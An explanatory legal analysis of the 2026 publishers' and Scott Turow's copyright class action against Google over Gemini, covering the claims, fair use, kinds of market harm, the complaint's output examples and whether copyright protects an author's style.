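# Market Harm and Imitation of Authors' Styles in the Publishers' Lawsuit over Google's Gemini

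## What is the lawsuit about, and how does fair use work?

*Hachette Book Group v. Google* is a copyright lawsuit over Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Three publishers filed it on 10 July 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, together with the novelist Scott Turow and a company he runs. They allege that Google copied millions of books and journal articles without permission or payment, and that Gemini now produces text that people use in place of those works. No court has yet tested the allegations.

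Hachette publishes general trade books under imprints such as Little, Brown and Orbit. Cengage publishes textbooks, and Elsevier publishes scientific and medical journals, among them *The Lancet* and *Cell*. Turow writes legal thrillers, of which *Presumed Innocent* is the best known. His company, S.C.R.I.B.E., Inc., owns the copyrights in his books, which is why it appears as a fifth plaintiff. The five want to bring a class action, meaning a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position. Here that would be the owners of US-registered copyrights in books and journal articles that Google copied without authorisation, and a judge would first have to approve the class. In Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the plaintiffs list 18 examples, the Sample Works, which range from a children's novel about a robot to a barbering textbook and a review of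 liver cancer drugs. (Turow's *Innocent* is on the list twice, once for Hachette and once for Turow, so there are really 17 titles.)

### How training makes copies

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. To build one, developers first gather an enormous amount of text and remove duplicates, menus and error messages. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. During training, the model receives a run of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token the author actually wrote a little more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The finished model is a set of parameters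 rather than a collection of books, but it can still reproduce some passages from its training text nearly word for word, which engineers call regurgitation.

Copying happens at several points before any user types a question. Someone has to download the books or move them from another system. Cleaning and tokenising the text each produce another copy, and computers copy it again when they load it into memory for processing. The plaintiffs allege that Google repeats much of this for each new version of Gemini. US copyright law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, so a developer in principle needs permission or a legal excuse for these copies, even if no one ever reads them.

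### The four counts

A count is a separate legal claim. The plaintiffs bring four:

1. Copying from Google Books and other Google services. Publishers and authors supplied digital files so that people could search them in Google Books, buy them in Google Play Books or find them through Google Scholar. The plaintiffs allege that Google reused them as AI training material.
2. Copying through web scrapes. Google built a dataset called C4 out of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. The plaintiffs allege that C4 contains books from the pirate site Z-Library and text from behind the paywall of Scribd, a subscription library.
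3. Copying in training, which covers the reproduction of the text while Google develops and trains each model.
4. Removal of copyright management information, such as copyright notices and authors' names. This claim falls under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and not under the ordinary law of infringement.

Only the first count is specific to Google. After ten years of litigation over Google Books, the federal appeals court for New York ruled in 2015 that Google could lawfully scan entire books to offer a search engine that shows short snippets. The plaintiffs read that ruling as permitting copying only for search. They also quote an internal Google document in which, they say, staff called the use of publishers' Play Books files for AI "highly problematic for Google". They argue that the copying in the first two counts was infringement regardless of how Google later used the copies.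 If a court agrees, Google will need a defence for how it obtained the books as well as for training on them.

None of the four counts is about what Gemini writes, although the plaintiffs spend some fourteen pages on its outputs, including near-verbatim textbook passages and a sequel to Scott Turow's *Presumed Innocent*. The three infringement counts all concern copies that Google made while collecting text and training on it, and the proposed class consists of people whose works Google copied in those ways. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that any particular output is substantially similar to an earlier work, meaning that it takes enough protected expression from that work to infringe. But even if they persuaded a jury that the Turow sequel infringes, that finding wouldn't establish any of their counts. They may have chosen these claims because they are bringing a class action.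 Whether Google copied a dataset has the same answer for everyone in the class, whereas whether an output infringes depends on the book, the prompt and the text Gemini produced.

### Fair use and the burden of proof

The outputs matter anyway, because Google will almost certainly plead fair use, the defence in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

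1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The main issue here is usually whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. A transformative use weighs towards fair use.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Novels generally get stronger protection than factual writing.
3. The amount and importance of what the defendant took, relative to the whole work. Training normally takes all of it, though the Google Books ruling shows that copying a whole book does not rule out fair use.
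4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the four factors together, case by case, without a formula. Gemini's outputs are relevant to the fourth factor. If Google trained on a novel and the resulting product takes readers away from that novel, the plaintiffs can present the lost readers as an effect of copying the novel for training. They hope to establish that they can do this without showing that the competing text is itself illegal.

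Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to raise and prove it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", and added that a defendant would struggle to carry the burden without favourable evidence about the relevant markets. In principle, then, Google has to address market harm even if the publishers produce no evidence. No sensible copyright owner relies on this, because a defendant who offers some evidence that sales held up will probably win the point if nobody contradicts it.

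Harm also matters for remedies. A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of lost sales and range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner can instead seek actual damages, which require proof of a loss, plus the infringer's profits. The plaintiffs reserve both options. They also want a permanent injunction, which would require them to show an injury that money cannot repair. This is presumably why "irreparably harmed" appears in every count. The fourth count also depends partly on fair use, because removing copyright information is illegal only where it would help or hide an infringement, and fair use is not infringement.

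### Complaint, motion to dismiss, summary judgment

The weight that a statement about market harm deserves depends on the stage of the case. A complaint contains one side's allegations. If the defendant files a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would add up to a legal claim, so surviving the motion doesn't prove the allegations. For example, Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports on an older California case that writers and illustrators brought against Google. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed claims about ten AI models, which did not include Gemini, because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models. She let some other infringement claims continue.

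Summary judgment comes later, after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. The judge rules without a trial if the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. Fair use depends so heavily on facts that courts usually decide it at this stage or after a trial. OpenAI (2026) moved for summary judgment in September in the book cases against it in the same New York court. Its brief includes sections on how the company transforms training data and how it prevents regurgitation. *Hachette* is far from that stage. The plaintiffs chose the prompts and outputs in the complaint, and Google has not yet had a chance to show how typical they are.

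### Three kinds of market harm

"Market harm" covers several kinds of loss, and courts treat them differently. Suppose a publisher sells a novel about a harbour pilot who smuggles letters.

Direct substitution happens when a reader asks a chatbot for a novel, gets back most of its chapters or a close retelling of its story, and doesn't buy the book. The publisher loses the sale because the output supplies the book's own expression, which is the part of a work that copyright protects.

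Market dilution, or indirect substitution, can occur even when the AI's output copies nothing. Suppose a reader who wants a sea story finds forty new AI-written ones in an online shop and buys one for a dollar. The publisher of the harbour pilot novel has lost a sale, even though the two books share no sentences, characters or plot, only a genre, which copyright does not cover.

The publisher can lose licence fees without any reader being involved. For example, a developer who might have paid $2,000 for permission to train on the novel instead trains on it without asking or paying.

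Direct substitution is the least controversial of these, since copyright exists to prevent copies that replace the original. Dilution is much harder to argue, because the plaintiffs have to explain why a model's rival sea story should count against Google when a human author who read the harbour pilot novel and then wrote one would owe nobody anything. They answer that Gemini can compete at such speed and scale only because Google copied their books first.

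Counting lost licence fees as market harm is circular, because Google deprived the publishers of a fee only if the law required it to ask permission, which is what the court has to decide. The plaintiffs reply that a licensing market already exists, pointing out that Google licenses Gemini training content from the Associated Press, Reddit and Shutterstock. These deals are a reasonable answer to the objection that the market is hypothetical, but they don't settle whether the law entitles publishers to a fee, because companies also pay for convenient access or to avoid a lawsuit.

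The plaintiffs also mention lost sales of authorised copies that Google could have bought but did not. This loss seems minor, perhaps one sale per title, and where publishers had already given Google the file, it isn't clear that Google would have bought a copy.

### The attempt to join the California case

Before the publishers sued in New York, Hachette and Cengage tried to join the writers' and illustrators' case in California, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, which began in July 2023. When they asked to join in January 2026, the plaintiffs were asking Judge Lee to certify a class that would include publishers. Google had objected, partly because authors and publishers may hold different rights in the same book. *Publishers Move to Intervene in Class Action Suit Against Google*, a press release from the Association of American Publishers, presents the move as a way to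 resolve such questions by having publishers speak for themselves.

Google opposed it. Google (2026) later complained that the publishers had waited two and a half years, then brought new theories and witnesses days before fact discovery closed. It also said its investigation had found problems with their ownership of the sample books. According to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Strike Back Against Google in Infringement Suit*, the publishers replied that Google's "professed misunderstanding of ownership" showed exactly what they could contribute. The hearing on 20 February seems to have gone badly for them. Their lawyer conceded that the case "probably isn't the lane for publishers" if the judge did not certify a class, and Judge Lee answered that this sounded like hedging their bets.

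On 10 July, with that request still undecided, the two publishers sued in New York together with Elsevier and Turow, and then asked to withdraw from California. The Association of American Publishers' *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Google* says this was because some of their claims fall outside the proposed California class. According to Google, the additions in the New York suit include journal articles, the removal of copyright information, and works that Google copied but never used for training. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Judge Lee refused Google's request that the publishers reimburse its legal fees, but voiced concern about a new suit "3,000 miles away" from the existing one.

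### What Google has said

TheWrap's *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI* reports that Google did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Google's court papers that summer dealt with procedure. Its *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference* (2026), a letter of 10 August, argued only that the case belongs in California and did not mention fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026), Judge Loretta Preska heard argument on Google's request to move the case on 8 October and reserved her decision.

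Google set out its general position in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a policy paper published a month before the suit. The paper calls training on "publicly available web data" a "transformative, non-expressive use" and compares it to an art student taking inspiration from a gallery. "Non-expressive" means, roughly, that the developer uses the text for its patterns and not to give anyone the author's expression to read. The plaintiffs say instead that training uses the expressive content for its own sake. The paper also says that Google pays for "access to and delivery of" some specialised, non-public material. The wording is careful, since Google can pay for access without conceding that training requires a licence.

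Both this paper and Google's undated post *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* defend training on openly available web content. This defense addresses at most part of the complaint. Neither contains an argument for reusing files that publishers supplied for search or sale. In the post, Google also says developers should take reasonable steps to avoid training in ways that circumvent paywalls, and the plaintiffs accuse Google of something close to such circumvention.

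Google also wants courts to judge copyright by outputs, asking whether a specific piece of text copies an existing work. In the post, it accepts that market competition between the two works can be relevant to that judgement. The publishers want courts to weigh competition against the training itself, counting the total competition from everything Gemini writes, including text that doesn't copy anyone's work.

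## How does the complaint say Gemini's output replaces books?

In paragraphs 100 to 133 of the complaint, Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs explain how they think Google has cost them money. They first allege two losses that would exist even if Gemini had produced no text, and then discuss its output, which they call "an infinite substitution machine".

### Lost sales and licence fees

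The plaintiffs devote a single paragraph of the complaint to lost sales of copies that Google could have bought. They don't estimate the total, and it can't be large by the standards of the case. At $20 a copy, a million books would have cost Google $20 million, whereas the minimum statutory damages for a million works would be $750 million.

The plaintiffs devote five paragraphs to licence fees. They allege that Google, which already has deals for Gemini training content, is negotiating with at least 20 more news publishers, and they point to Microsoft's plan for a marketplace where publishers could set terms for AI use. Elsewhere in the complaint, they quote Gemini's lead engineer as saying "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess". If the quotation is accurate and in context, it suggests that Google declined to pay because it already had the files, not because no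 licence was available. But the Google deals they name cover news, social media posts and images. The plaintiffs say that AI companies routinely license books and journal articles too, but they don't name an agreement or a price, so it's unclear what a licence for a novel would have cost.

### Near-verbatim text

The plaintiffs list five kinds of Gemini output that they say substitute for books: near-verbatim copies, summaries, knockoffs, a flood of new works, and unauthorised derivative works such as sequels. They allege that Gemini produces substitutes for all 17 Sample Works, although the outputs they quote or describe in this part of the complaint correspond to only six of them. If an output contains protected expression, a sale lost to it is direct substitution; otherwise, the plaintiffs have to rely on market dilution.

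The plaintiffs' example of near-verbatim copying is *Principles of Economics*, a Cengage textbook by N. Gregory Mankiw. The first prompt asked for a brief table of contents for a principles of economics textbook, without mentioning Mankiw. Gemini returned part and chapter titles almost identical to his, at least for the 12 chapters shown. A second prompt asked Gemini to draft the section titled "Our First Model: The Circular-Flow Diagram", and it returned the textbook's own explanation without crediting Mankiw or Cengage. The plaintiffs print about 220 words of this output, which match the book except that Gemini added a subheading, changed "and so on" to "and inventing", and changed "a circular-flow diagram" to "the circular-flow diagram".

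That prose is protected expression, even though the economics in it is not. Any other author may explain how money and goods move between households and firms, but not in Mankiw's sentences. The passage is short, but courts have not asked for much. In the Second Circuit's *Twin Peaks Productions, Inc. v. Publications International, Ltd* (1993), the federal appeals court for New York found 89 copied lines of dialogue enough for substantial similarity, and cited a Supreme Court case about 300 to 400 copied words. (The Second Circuit's rulings bind the judge in New York. They would only be persuasive if Google succeeds in moving the case to California.)

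The table of contents is a weaker example. A title like "Elasticity and Its Application" is little more than a label, so the plaintiffs rely on Mankiw's selection and ordering of topics. Copyright can protect a creative arrangement, but textbooks for the same introductory course are bound to overlap in the topics they choose and how they order them.

It's hard to tell how much of the book a student could get this way. The second prompt contains the section's exact heading, which isn't among the chapter titles, so whoever wrote it presumably had the textbook. The plaintiffs show one section and don't say how many others they tried. Models also tend to memorise passages that recur often in their training text, and a standard explanation from a market-leading textbook may be one.

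### Summaries

The plaintiffs report that Gemini was prompted for an extended summary of Turow's *Innocent* "so that I do not have to buy the book". It produced about 2,000 words on the characters, themes and plot, including the surprise ending. The plaintiffs say this summary could easily replace the novel for a student assigned to read it, or for anyone else who would have bought it.

A summary can infringe copyright without repeating a sentence of the original. *Twin Peaks* concerned a 128-page guide to the television series that included 46 pages retelling the first eight episodes, with every twist in its original order. The Second Circuit treated the retelling as an abridgment, which the Copyright Act lists among derivative works. It also rejected the publisher's fair use defence because the guide revealed far more of the plot than commenting on it required. A brief plot description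 in a review would be different, and the judges contrasted the guide with very short opera synopses that a New York court had declined to ban in 1911.

They were less sure about market harm. They thought a viewer who had missed an episode might read the guide instead of renting the tape, and they noted the owner had already licensed two *Twin Peaks* books. Even so, they called the fourth factor "a fairly close question" and found that it favoured the owner "at least slightly".

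A 2,000-word summary of a whole novel is much more compressed than 46 pages on eight episodes, but it is much more detailed than a blurb, and a recent ruling suggests that it may be detailed enough to infringe. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who sits in the same New York court, considered ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's novels in the authors' case against OpenAI. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that Stein acknowledged the summaries left out some twists, but saw them as attempts to condense the setting, plot and characters. Publishers Weekly's *Authors' Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* quotes his view that an observer could find one of them substantially similar to the book because it conveyed the original's tone and feel "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes". The *Hachette*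 plaintiffs clearly had this ruling in mind when they wrote that Gemini's summary "parrots the plot, characters, and themes of the original".

Stein decided only that the authors had adequately pleaded a claim, as Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains. OpenAI can contest the claim again at summary judgment, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*. The result might also be different for Elsevier's articles. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) notes that in *The New York Times*'s case against Microsoft, Stein had found summaries of news articles not substantially similar to the originals.

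The difference presumably comes from the rule that copyright does not cover facts. A news story or a review of liver cancer drugs consists largely of facts, whereas Turow invented everything that happens to the hero of *Innocent*. In *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.* (1998), the leading New York authority on invented facts, the Second Circuit held that a quiz book with 643 questions about the sitcom *Seinfeld* took protected expression. A scriptwriter made up the scene in which Jerry puts a Pez dispenser on Elaine's leg during a piano recital, though it may look like a fact when it appears in a quiz. The actors' names are true facts that anyone may use.

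*Innocent* is therefore the kind of book that copyright protects most strongly against summaries. But a summary may not replace many sales, because students could find summaries of well-known novels online before Gemini existed, and people who read thrillers for pleasure don't usually want 2,000 words that give away the ending.

### Knockoffs

The plaintiffs use "knockoffs" to mean imitations close enough in plot, characters or other details to replace the original for many readers. In response to a prompt to "prepare" Lemony Snicket's *"Who Could That Be at This Hour?"* from the beginning, Gemini opened with the novel's first three sentences, slightly altered, and then produced a different text with the same people and places. These include S. Theodora Markson, Ellington Feint and the town of Stain'd-by-the-Sea, which no longer has any sea and is known for ink from octopuses. Copyright covers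 details like these for the same reason that it covers the Pez dispenser. Some of the plaintiffs' other parallels are weak, such as both versions opening in a tea shop near a train or subway.

The reply is an odd substitute, however, because it stopped following the requested book after three sentences. Anyone who wanted Snicket's novel would still have to buy it, unless they didn't notice the difference.

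Peter Brown's *The Wild Robot* is a better example for the plaintiffs. When asked for a children's story "inspired by" it, Gemini produced nearly 8,500 words in 20 chapters within minutes. Brown's robot is Roz, unit 7134, and Gemini's is Seven, unit 734. Each robot wakes after a crash, accidentally kills a family of geese and raises the gosling from the one surviving egg. Each learns the animals' language, builds a lodge with a beaver's help and shelters predators and prey there through a hard winter. So many specific events recur that a court could well find substantial similarity even if no sentence matches, although copyright would not stop another author from writing about a robot that adopts an orphaned animal.

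The plaintiffs took this list of parallels from Gemini. They report that Gemini also wrote that "it would likely constitute copyright infringement" in response to a separate prompt for a thorough assessment of the story. That statement has little value as evidence, because a language model can write a plausible legal opinion for either side. The parallels, however, are easy to check against the two texts.

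The plaintiffs quote no output for journal articles. They allege that Gemini writes summaries and seemingly complete articles that follow the organisation of real ones and copy the authors' statements of purpose and method, but that it invents the data, the source of the data and some of the citations. This is probably the weakest of the knockoff allegations. Scientific papers share much of their organisation, copyright does not cover methods, and data that Gemini made up can't have come from the article. The allegation therefore depends on the authors' wording, and the plaintiffs don't show that Gemini copied any.

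An oncologist who needs the results of a trial can't use fictional ones. The plaintiffs answer that most users won't spot the errors, and so won't subscribe to the AI research tools that some journal publishers have built on their own articles. They add that fake science misinforms the public and reflects badly on publishers. That may be true, but the Second Circuit held in *Castle Rock* that the fourth fair use factor concerns uses that take over a work's market, not those that merely suppress demand for it. If fabricated articles led libraries to trust Elsevier less, Elsevier would lose money, but nothing would have replaced its journals.

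### The flood, and the 39-cent novel

The plaintiffs argue that Gemini lets people produce books so fast that human authors lose sales and attention to them. This flooding allegation doesn't depend on Gemini's text resembling a particular book. Near the start of the complaint, the plaintiffs give the example of a 100-page murder mystery about a seaside town and its secrets, which they say Gemini can write in 20 minutes for $0.39. Hachette and Cengage had already used this example in January, when they tried to join the California case (*Publishers Seek to Join Class Action Against Google*, Publishers Weekly).

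The plaintiffs give no prompt, model version or excerpt for this book, and they don't name the mystery that it supposedly replaces. The figures are believable all the same. A hundred pages is roughly 25,000 to 30,000 words, and the plaintiffs quote elsewhere from a Gemini story of nearly 23,000. The price works out at less than two cents per thousand words. (A typical crime novel is about three times as long, but at that rate it would still cost little more than a dollar.)

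Gemini can produce a book-length text for almost nothing, which no human author could match, but readers don't choose books by what they cost to write. A murder mystery takes hours to read, and saving ten dollars matters little if the solution makes no sense. To connect the 39-cent production cost to a lost sale, the plaintiffs would have to show that people choose to read such books and that some of these people would otherwise have bought one of theirs. They mention no reader or buyer of the seaside mystery. If someone asks Gemini for a mystery and reads it, the book never appears in any shop's data, so any lost sale would be hard for the plaintiffs to prove and hard for Google to rule out.

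The plaintiffs cite online posts by people who used Gemini to write books, such as "How Gemini co-authored my first ever E Book" and one by a parent who made a storybook in under three minutes. These posts show that the books exist but not that they sell. The plaintiffs also describe an author of 171 books in seven years who left a stray AI prompt in a published text, but they don't say that the AI was Gemini. Their claims about Amazon concern AI-written books in general.

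As the plaintiffs describe it, the seaside mystery contains nobody's protected expression. A murder, a small town and some secrets are conventions of the genre. They also describe *Twin Peaks*, and the Second Circuit said that even the owner of that series could not reserve for itself every book that wanted to cash in on it. Any sale that the seaside mystery takes is therefore pure market dilution. (Under the same heading the plaintiffs put a travel-guide introduction in the manner of a Hachette author, which raises the separate question of style.)

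The plaintiffs have some support for their claim that Gemini could not compete in this way without their works. They quote internal Google documents in which, they say, staff found that training on public-domain books alone lowered performance on several benchmarks. But a model with lower benchmark scores might still be able to write a saleable mystery.

### Study guides and sequels

The plaintiffs give two examples of Gemini producing derivative works, which only the copyright owner may authorise. One is a study guide to chapter 5 of James Stewart's *Calculus: Early Transcendentals*, a Cengage textbook. They say that the guide follows Stewart's choice of material, section titles, order, methods and examples, and that a student who can get the guide free is less likely to buy the textbook or its accompanying materials.

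*Castle Rock* helps Cengage on market harm. The owner of *Seinfeld* had shown almost no interest in publishing quiz books, the show's audience had grown since the quiz came out, and the network had given copies away. The Second Circuit still counted the fourth factor in the owner's favour, because an owner may choose not to enter a market for derivative works. Cengage doesn't need to rely on that right, since educational publishers already sell study aids and solutions manuals. But the quiz tested invented events, which copyright protects, whereas it doesn't protect the calculus that Stewart teaches. A guide that reuses Stewart's worked examples or explanations would take protected expression, while one that teaches the same topics in the same order probably would not. The plaintiffs quote only a couple of phrases from the guide, too little to show which kind it is.

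The complaint's other example is Gemini's sequel to *Presumed Innocent*, which runs to nearly 23,000 words. In the excerpt, Rusty Sabich, the lawyer tried for murder in the original novel, is now a judge and looks back on the case four years later. The lawyers Sandy Stern and Tommy Molto return, as does Turow's fictional Kindle County. The text could take sales from *Innocent*, Turow's own sequel, or from any further sequel he might write or license. Its readers have no particular reason to skip *Presumed Innocent*.

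The closest precedent is the Second Circuit's *Salinger v. Colting* (2010). The Swedish writer Fredrik Colting had published a novel in which, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Salinger v. Colting*, a 76-year-old Holden Caulfield haunts a fictional J. D. Salinger aged 90. Judge Deborah Batts barred US publication in 2009, and the appeals court vacated her order without holding that unauthorised sequels are lawful. Proskauer's *Second Circuit Adopts More Stringent Standard* (2010) explains that the appeals judges held that a court may no longer presume irreparable harm just because the copyright owner is likely to win.

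The Second Circuit judges leaned heavily towards Salinger on infringement. Beattie's Book Blog (2010), reposting a BBC report, quotes them as finding most of the relevant matters "either undisputed or readily established in his favour". They did not finally decide whether Colting had infringed, and Publishers Weekly's *Second Circuit Vacates Injunction in Salinger Case* (2010) reports that the case went back to Judge Batts to reconsider the injunction.

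The ruling therefore supports Turow's view of the Gemini sequel, though it makes an injunction harder to get. Judge Stein's decision in the OpenAI case also supports Turow on infringement. Publishers Weekly reports that Stein thought even ChatGPT's outlines for sequels could be substantially similar to the originals, and an outline contains much less of a novel than a 23,000-word narrative does.

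In all three Second Circuit cases, the judges decided whether the defendants' own book was lawful. The cases help identify which of Gemini's outputs contain protected expression, but they don't settle how much the harm from those outputs should count against Google's copying for training.

### Guardrails and real users

Guardrails are controls that make a model refuse certain requests or that filter what it writes. Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs allege that Google knew Gemini would produce substitutes for books and failed to build effective guardrails, although its AI principles mention "respecting intellectual property rights". They say that Gemini encourages requests for substitutes with replies like "That's a fantastic idea!" and suggestions for further prompts. Their evidence that the guardrails don't work is mainly Gemini's outputs. They don't describe Gemini's controls,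 or say how often it refused or how many attempts each example took.

Better guardrails could solve part of the problem. Software can compare an output with the text of a book and block long matches, which would stop the Mankiw passage. A retold plot is harder to detect, though Google could train Gemini to decline requests for Turow sequels. Neither measure would stop the seaside mystery, because it doesn't copy anyone's text or story. Yet the plaintiffs fault Google for failing to prevent substitutes that are "substantially similar or otherwise". Taken literally, this would require Gemini to decline requests for murder mysteries.

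The plaintiffs never say that real users made the requests they quote. The words "so that I do not have to buy the book" suggest that somebody wrote at least that one for the lawsuit. The outputs can still be relevant because, as the Second Circuit noted in *Castle Rock*, courts also consider what would happen to the market if the defendant's conduct became widespread. By October 2025 the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users. If one in 100,000 of them asked for a detailed summary of a novel each month, Gemini would write more than 6,500. The true rate could be far higher or lower, and the plaintiffs offer no estimate. They do allege that Google keeps Gemini's outputs for training, so it may eventually be possible to estimate the rate from Google's records.

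| Kind of substitute | Example | Protected expression? | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim text | A section of Mankiw's economics textbook | Yes in the prose, doubtful in the table of contents | Direct substitution |
| Summary | 2,000 words on *Innocent* | Probably, since it retells an invented plot in detail | Direct substitution |
| Knockoff of a novel | The Snicket imitation and the *Wild Robot* story | Very likely | Direct substitution, though the Snicket text is a poor replacement |
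| Knockoff of a journal article | Articles with invented data | Little, unless Gemini copied the authors' wording | Mostly market dilution, plus damage to reputation |
| Flooding | The 100-page murder mystery for $0.39 | None, as the plaintiffs describe it | Market dilution |
| Derivative work: study guide | Guide to chapter 5 of Stewart's *Calculus* | Unclear from the phrases quoted | Direct substitution if it reuses Stewart's explanations or examples, otherwise market dilution |
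| Derivative work: sequel | 23,000-word sequel to *Presumed Innocent* | Very likely | Direct substitution, mainly for Turow's own or licensed sequels |

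## What does the complaint allege about authors' styles, and does copyright protect a style?

In paragraph 8 of their complaint in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Google LLC*, the plaintiffs write that Gemini "tailors outputs to mimic the expressive elements and creative choices of specific authors". They don't use the word "style" there, presumably because copyright doesn't protect style, whereas "expressive elements" sounds like something it does protect. Later they write more directly of Scott Turow's "writing style" and the "local insider voice" of Becky Lomax, who writes for Hachette's Moon travel guides.

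### Did Google design Gemini to imitate authors?

Paragraph 8 could mean that Google designed Gemini to imitate particular authors, or only that Gemini imitates an author when a user asks it to.

Some of the plaintiffs' language suggests that Google meant Gemini to imitate authors. The word "tailors" implies intent, and in their first paragraph they call Gemini a "purpose-built service designed to generate content that directly substitutes" for their works. Good evidence of this would be a training exercise in which Google rewarded Gemini for sounding like Turow, or a memo proposing one. The plaintiffs quote several internal Google documents, but these are about how much the company wanted books and how risky it was to use them, not about imitating an author.

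The plaintiffs' examples fit the weaker reading. The prompts for the imitations name an author or a book: Lomax and Moon, Lemony Snicket, Peter Brown's *The Wild Robot*, *Presumed Innocent*. When someone asked for an economics textbook's table of contents without naming an author, Gemini returned Mankiw's chapter titles, which is copying rather than imitating his style. The plaintiffs don't say that the 39-cent seaside mystery resembles any particular author's style.

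Ordinary training is enough to explain why Gemini can do this. A model predicts the next word of a Moon guide better if its parameters capture how Moon guides usually sound. If Lomax's name tends to appear near certain subjects and phrases, putting it in a prompt makes them more likely to appear in the reply. Google wouldn't have to build anything specifically for Lomax. The plaintiffs quote Google's description of generative AI as producing content "similar to the human-created content" it learned from. A general capacity to imitate is therefore part of the design, but that is very different from targeting specific authors.

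The fourth count also fits awkwardly with deliberate imitation. The plaintiffs allege there that Google stripped authors' names from books before training. A company that wanted Gemini to write like named authors would have had a reason to keep the names attached. (Gemini could still have learned who wrote what from reviews and interviews.)

Which reading is right may not matter much for the fourth fair use factor, since a publisher loses the same sale either way, but it matters more for the first. If Google trained Gemini to imitate the authors whose books it copied, it would have more trouble arguing that training had a purpose different from theirs. The answer also affects what Google could do to prevent imitation. If imitation depends on a user naming an author, Google could train Gemini to decline such requests, as OpenAI did in 2023 for images in the style of living artists. Users could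 still describe the style without naming the author, but they would need to know what to describe.

### The Watkins Glen guide

The Lomax example is the clearest because Gemini had no Lomax guide to the park to copy. Lomax has written Moon guides to Yellowstone and Glacier National Parks, but not to Watkins Glen State Park in New York. The prompt asked for a "Lomax/Moon-inspired introduction to a guide on Watkins Glen State Park", and Gemini produced the roughly 400 words that the plaintiffs print, titled "Moon Guide: Watkins Glen State Park".

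The plaintiffs call this a "convincing rendition" of four features of Lomax's writing. Three are easy to find in the text:

- The insider's voice is in the advice to arrive at dawn, because the tour buses come by 10 a.m.
- The narrative nature writing is in a sentence about a creek "slicing through soft shale and sandstone" for 10,000 years.
- The practical organisation is in headings like "Why Go" and "Know Before You Go".

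The other feature is an "ethical and conservationist tone", and nothing in the printed text is about conservation.

It's hard to say how much of this comes from Lomax. For Mankiw and Snicket, the plaintiffs set Gemini's output beside the original, but they print none of Lomax's prose. Instead, they quote Hachette's description of Moon guides as "notes from a trusted friend", which is meant to apply to every author in the series. Phrases such as "the crown jewel of the Finger Lakes" could come from almost any travel writer. One could test this by running the prompt again without "Lomax/Moon-inspired". If the two introductions came out much the same, the example would show only that Gemini can write a travel guide.

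Lomax doesn't own the facts about the park either. Anyone may write that the Gorge Trail has more than 800 steps or closes for the winter, and Gemini presumably got such facts from other sources. Without copied sentences or borrowed facts, Gemini could have taken little from Lomax except voice and approach.

The financial harm is also unclear. The Lomax title among the Sample Works is her guide to Glacier National Park in Montana, and an introduction to a gorge in New York won't stop a visitor to Glacier from buying it. The plaintiffs say that the text competes with existing travel guides, and that it would compete with a Watkins Glen guide by Lomax if Hachette ever published one. The Second Circuit protects markets that a copyright owner has not yet entered, as it did for *Seinfeld* quiz books, but those were markets for derivative works. A new guide to a different park would contain little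 or nothing from the Glacier guide, so it probably wouldn't be a derivative work. The plaintiffs seem to recognise the difficulty, because they put this example under "Flooding the market" and not under "Knockoffs and imitations". Any sales lost to the Watkins Glen text would be a form of market dilution.

Elsewhere the plaintiffs describe Gemini's imitations as "inferior" and "low-quality", and say that readers might take the Turow sequel as representative of his work. An imitation bad enough to damage an author's reputation is unlikely to be good enough to replace the author's book. Both harms could happen with different readers, but the plaintiffs can't easily rely on one output for both.

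### The prompt left in a published book

The plaintiffs don't say that anyone published the Watkins Glen text. As evidence that writers sell such imitations, they cite a book whose author accidentally left an AI prompt in the published text. In the prompt, the writer asked the AI to "rewrite" passages "to align more with" the work of another published author, whom the writer named. The plaintiffs identify neither author, but they say the one who left the prompt had released three books in three months.

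Unlike the others, this example involves a real writer who wanted to sound more like a specific competitor and then sold the result. It also supports the weaker reading of paragraph 8, since the user made the request. The writer was revising existing passages, so the aim was probably to borrow a style rather than a plot.

But the plaintiffs don't say that the AI was Gemini, or whether the rewritten passages resembled the named author's work, or whether any reader bought this book instead of that author's. The incident also doesn't show how common the practice is, because writers who delete their prompts leave no such evidence.

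### Why copyright doesn't protect style

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, processes, methods and concepts from copyright, no matter how an author expresses them. Style isn't on the list, but courts treat it similarly because it's a way of making works, not a particular work. In *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), a federal court in Illinois explained that Picasso could hold the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but other artists could paint three women in a Cubist manner as long as they didn't copy his picture.

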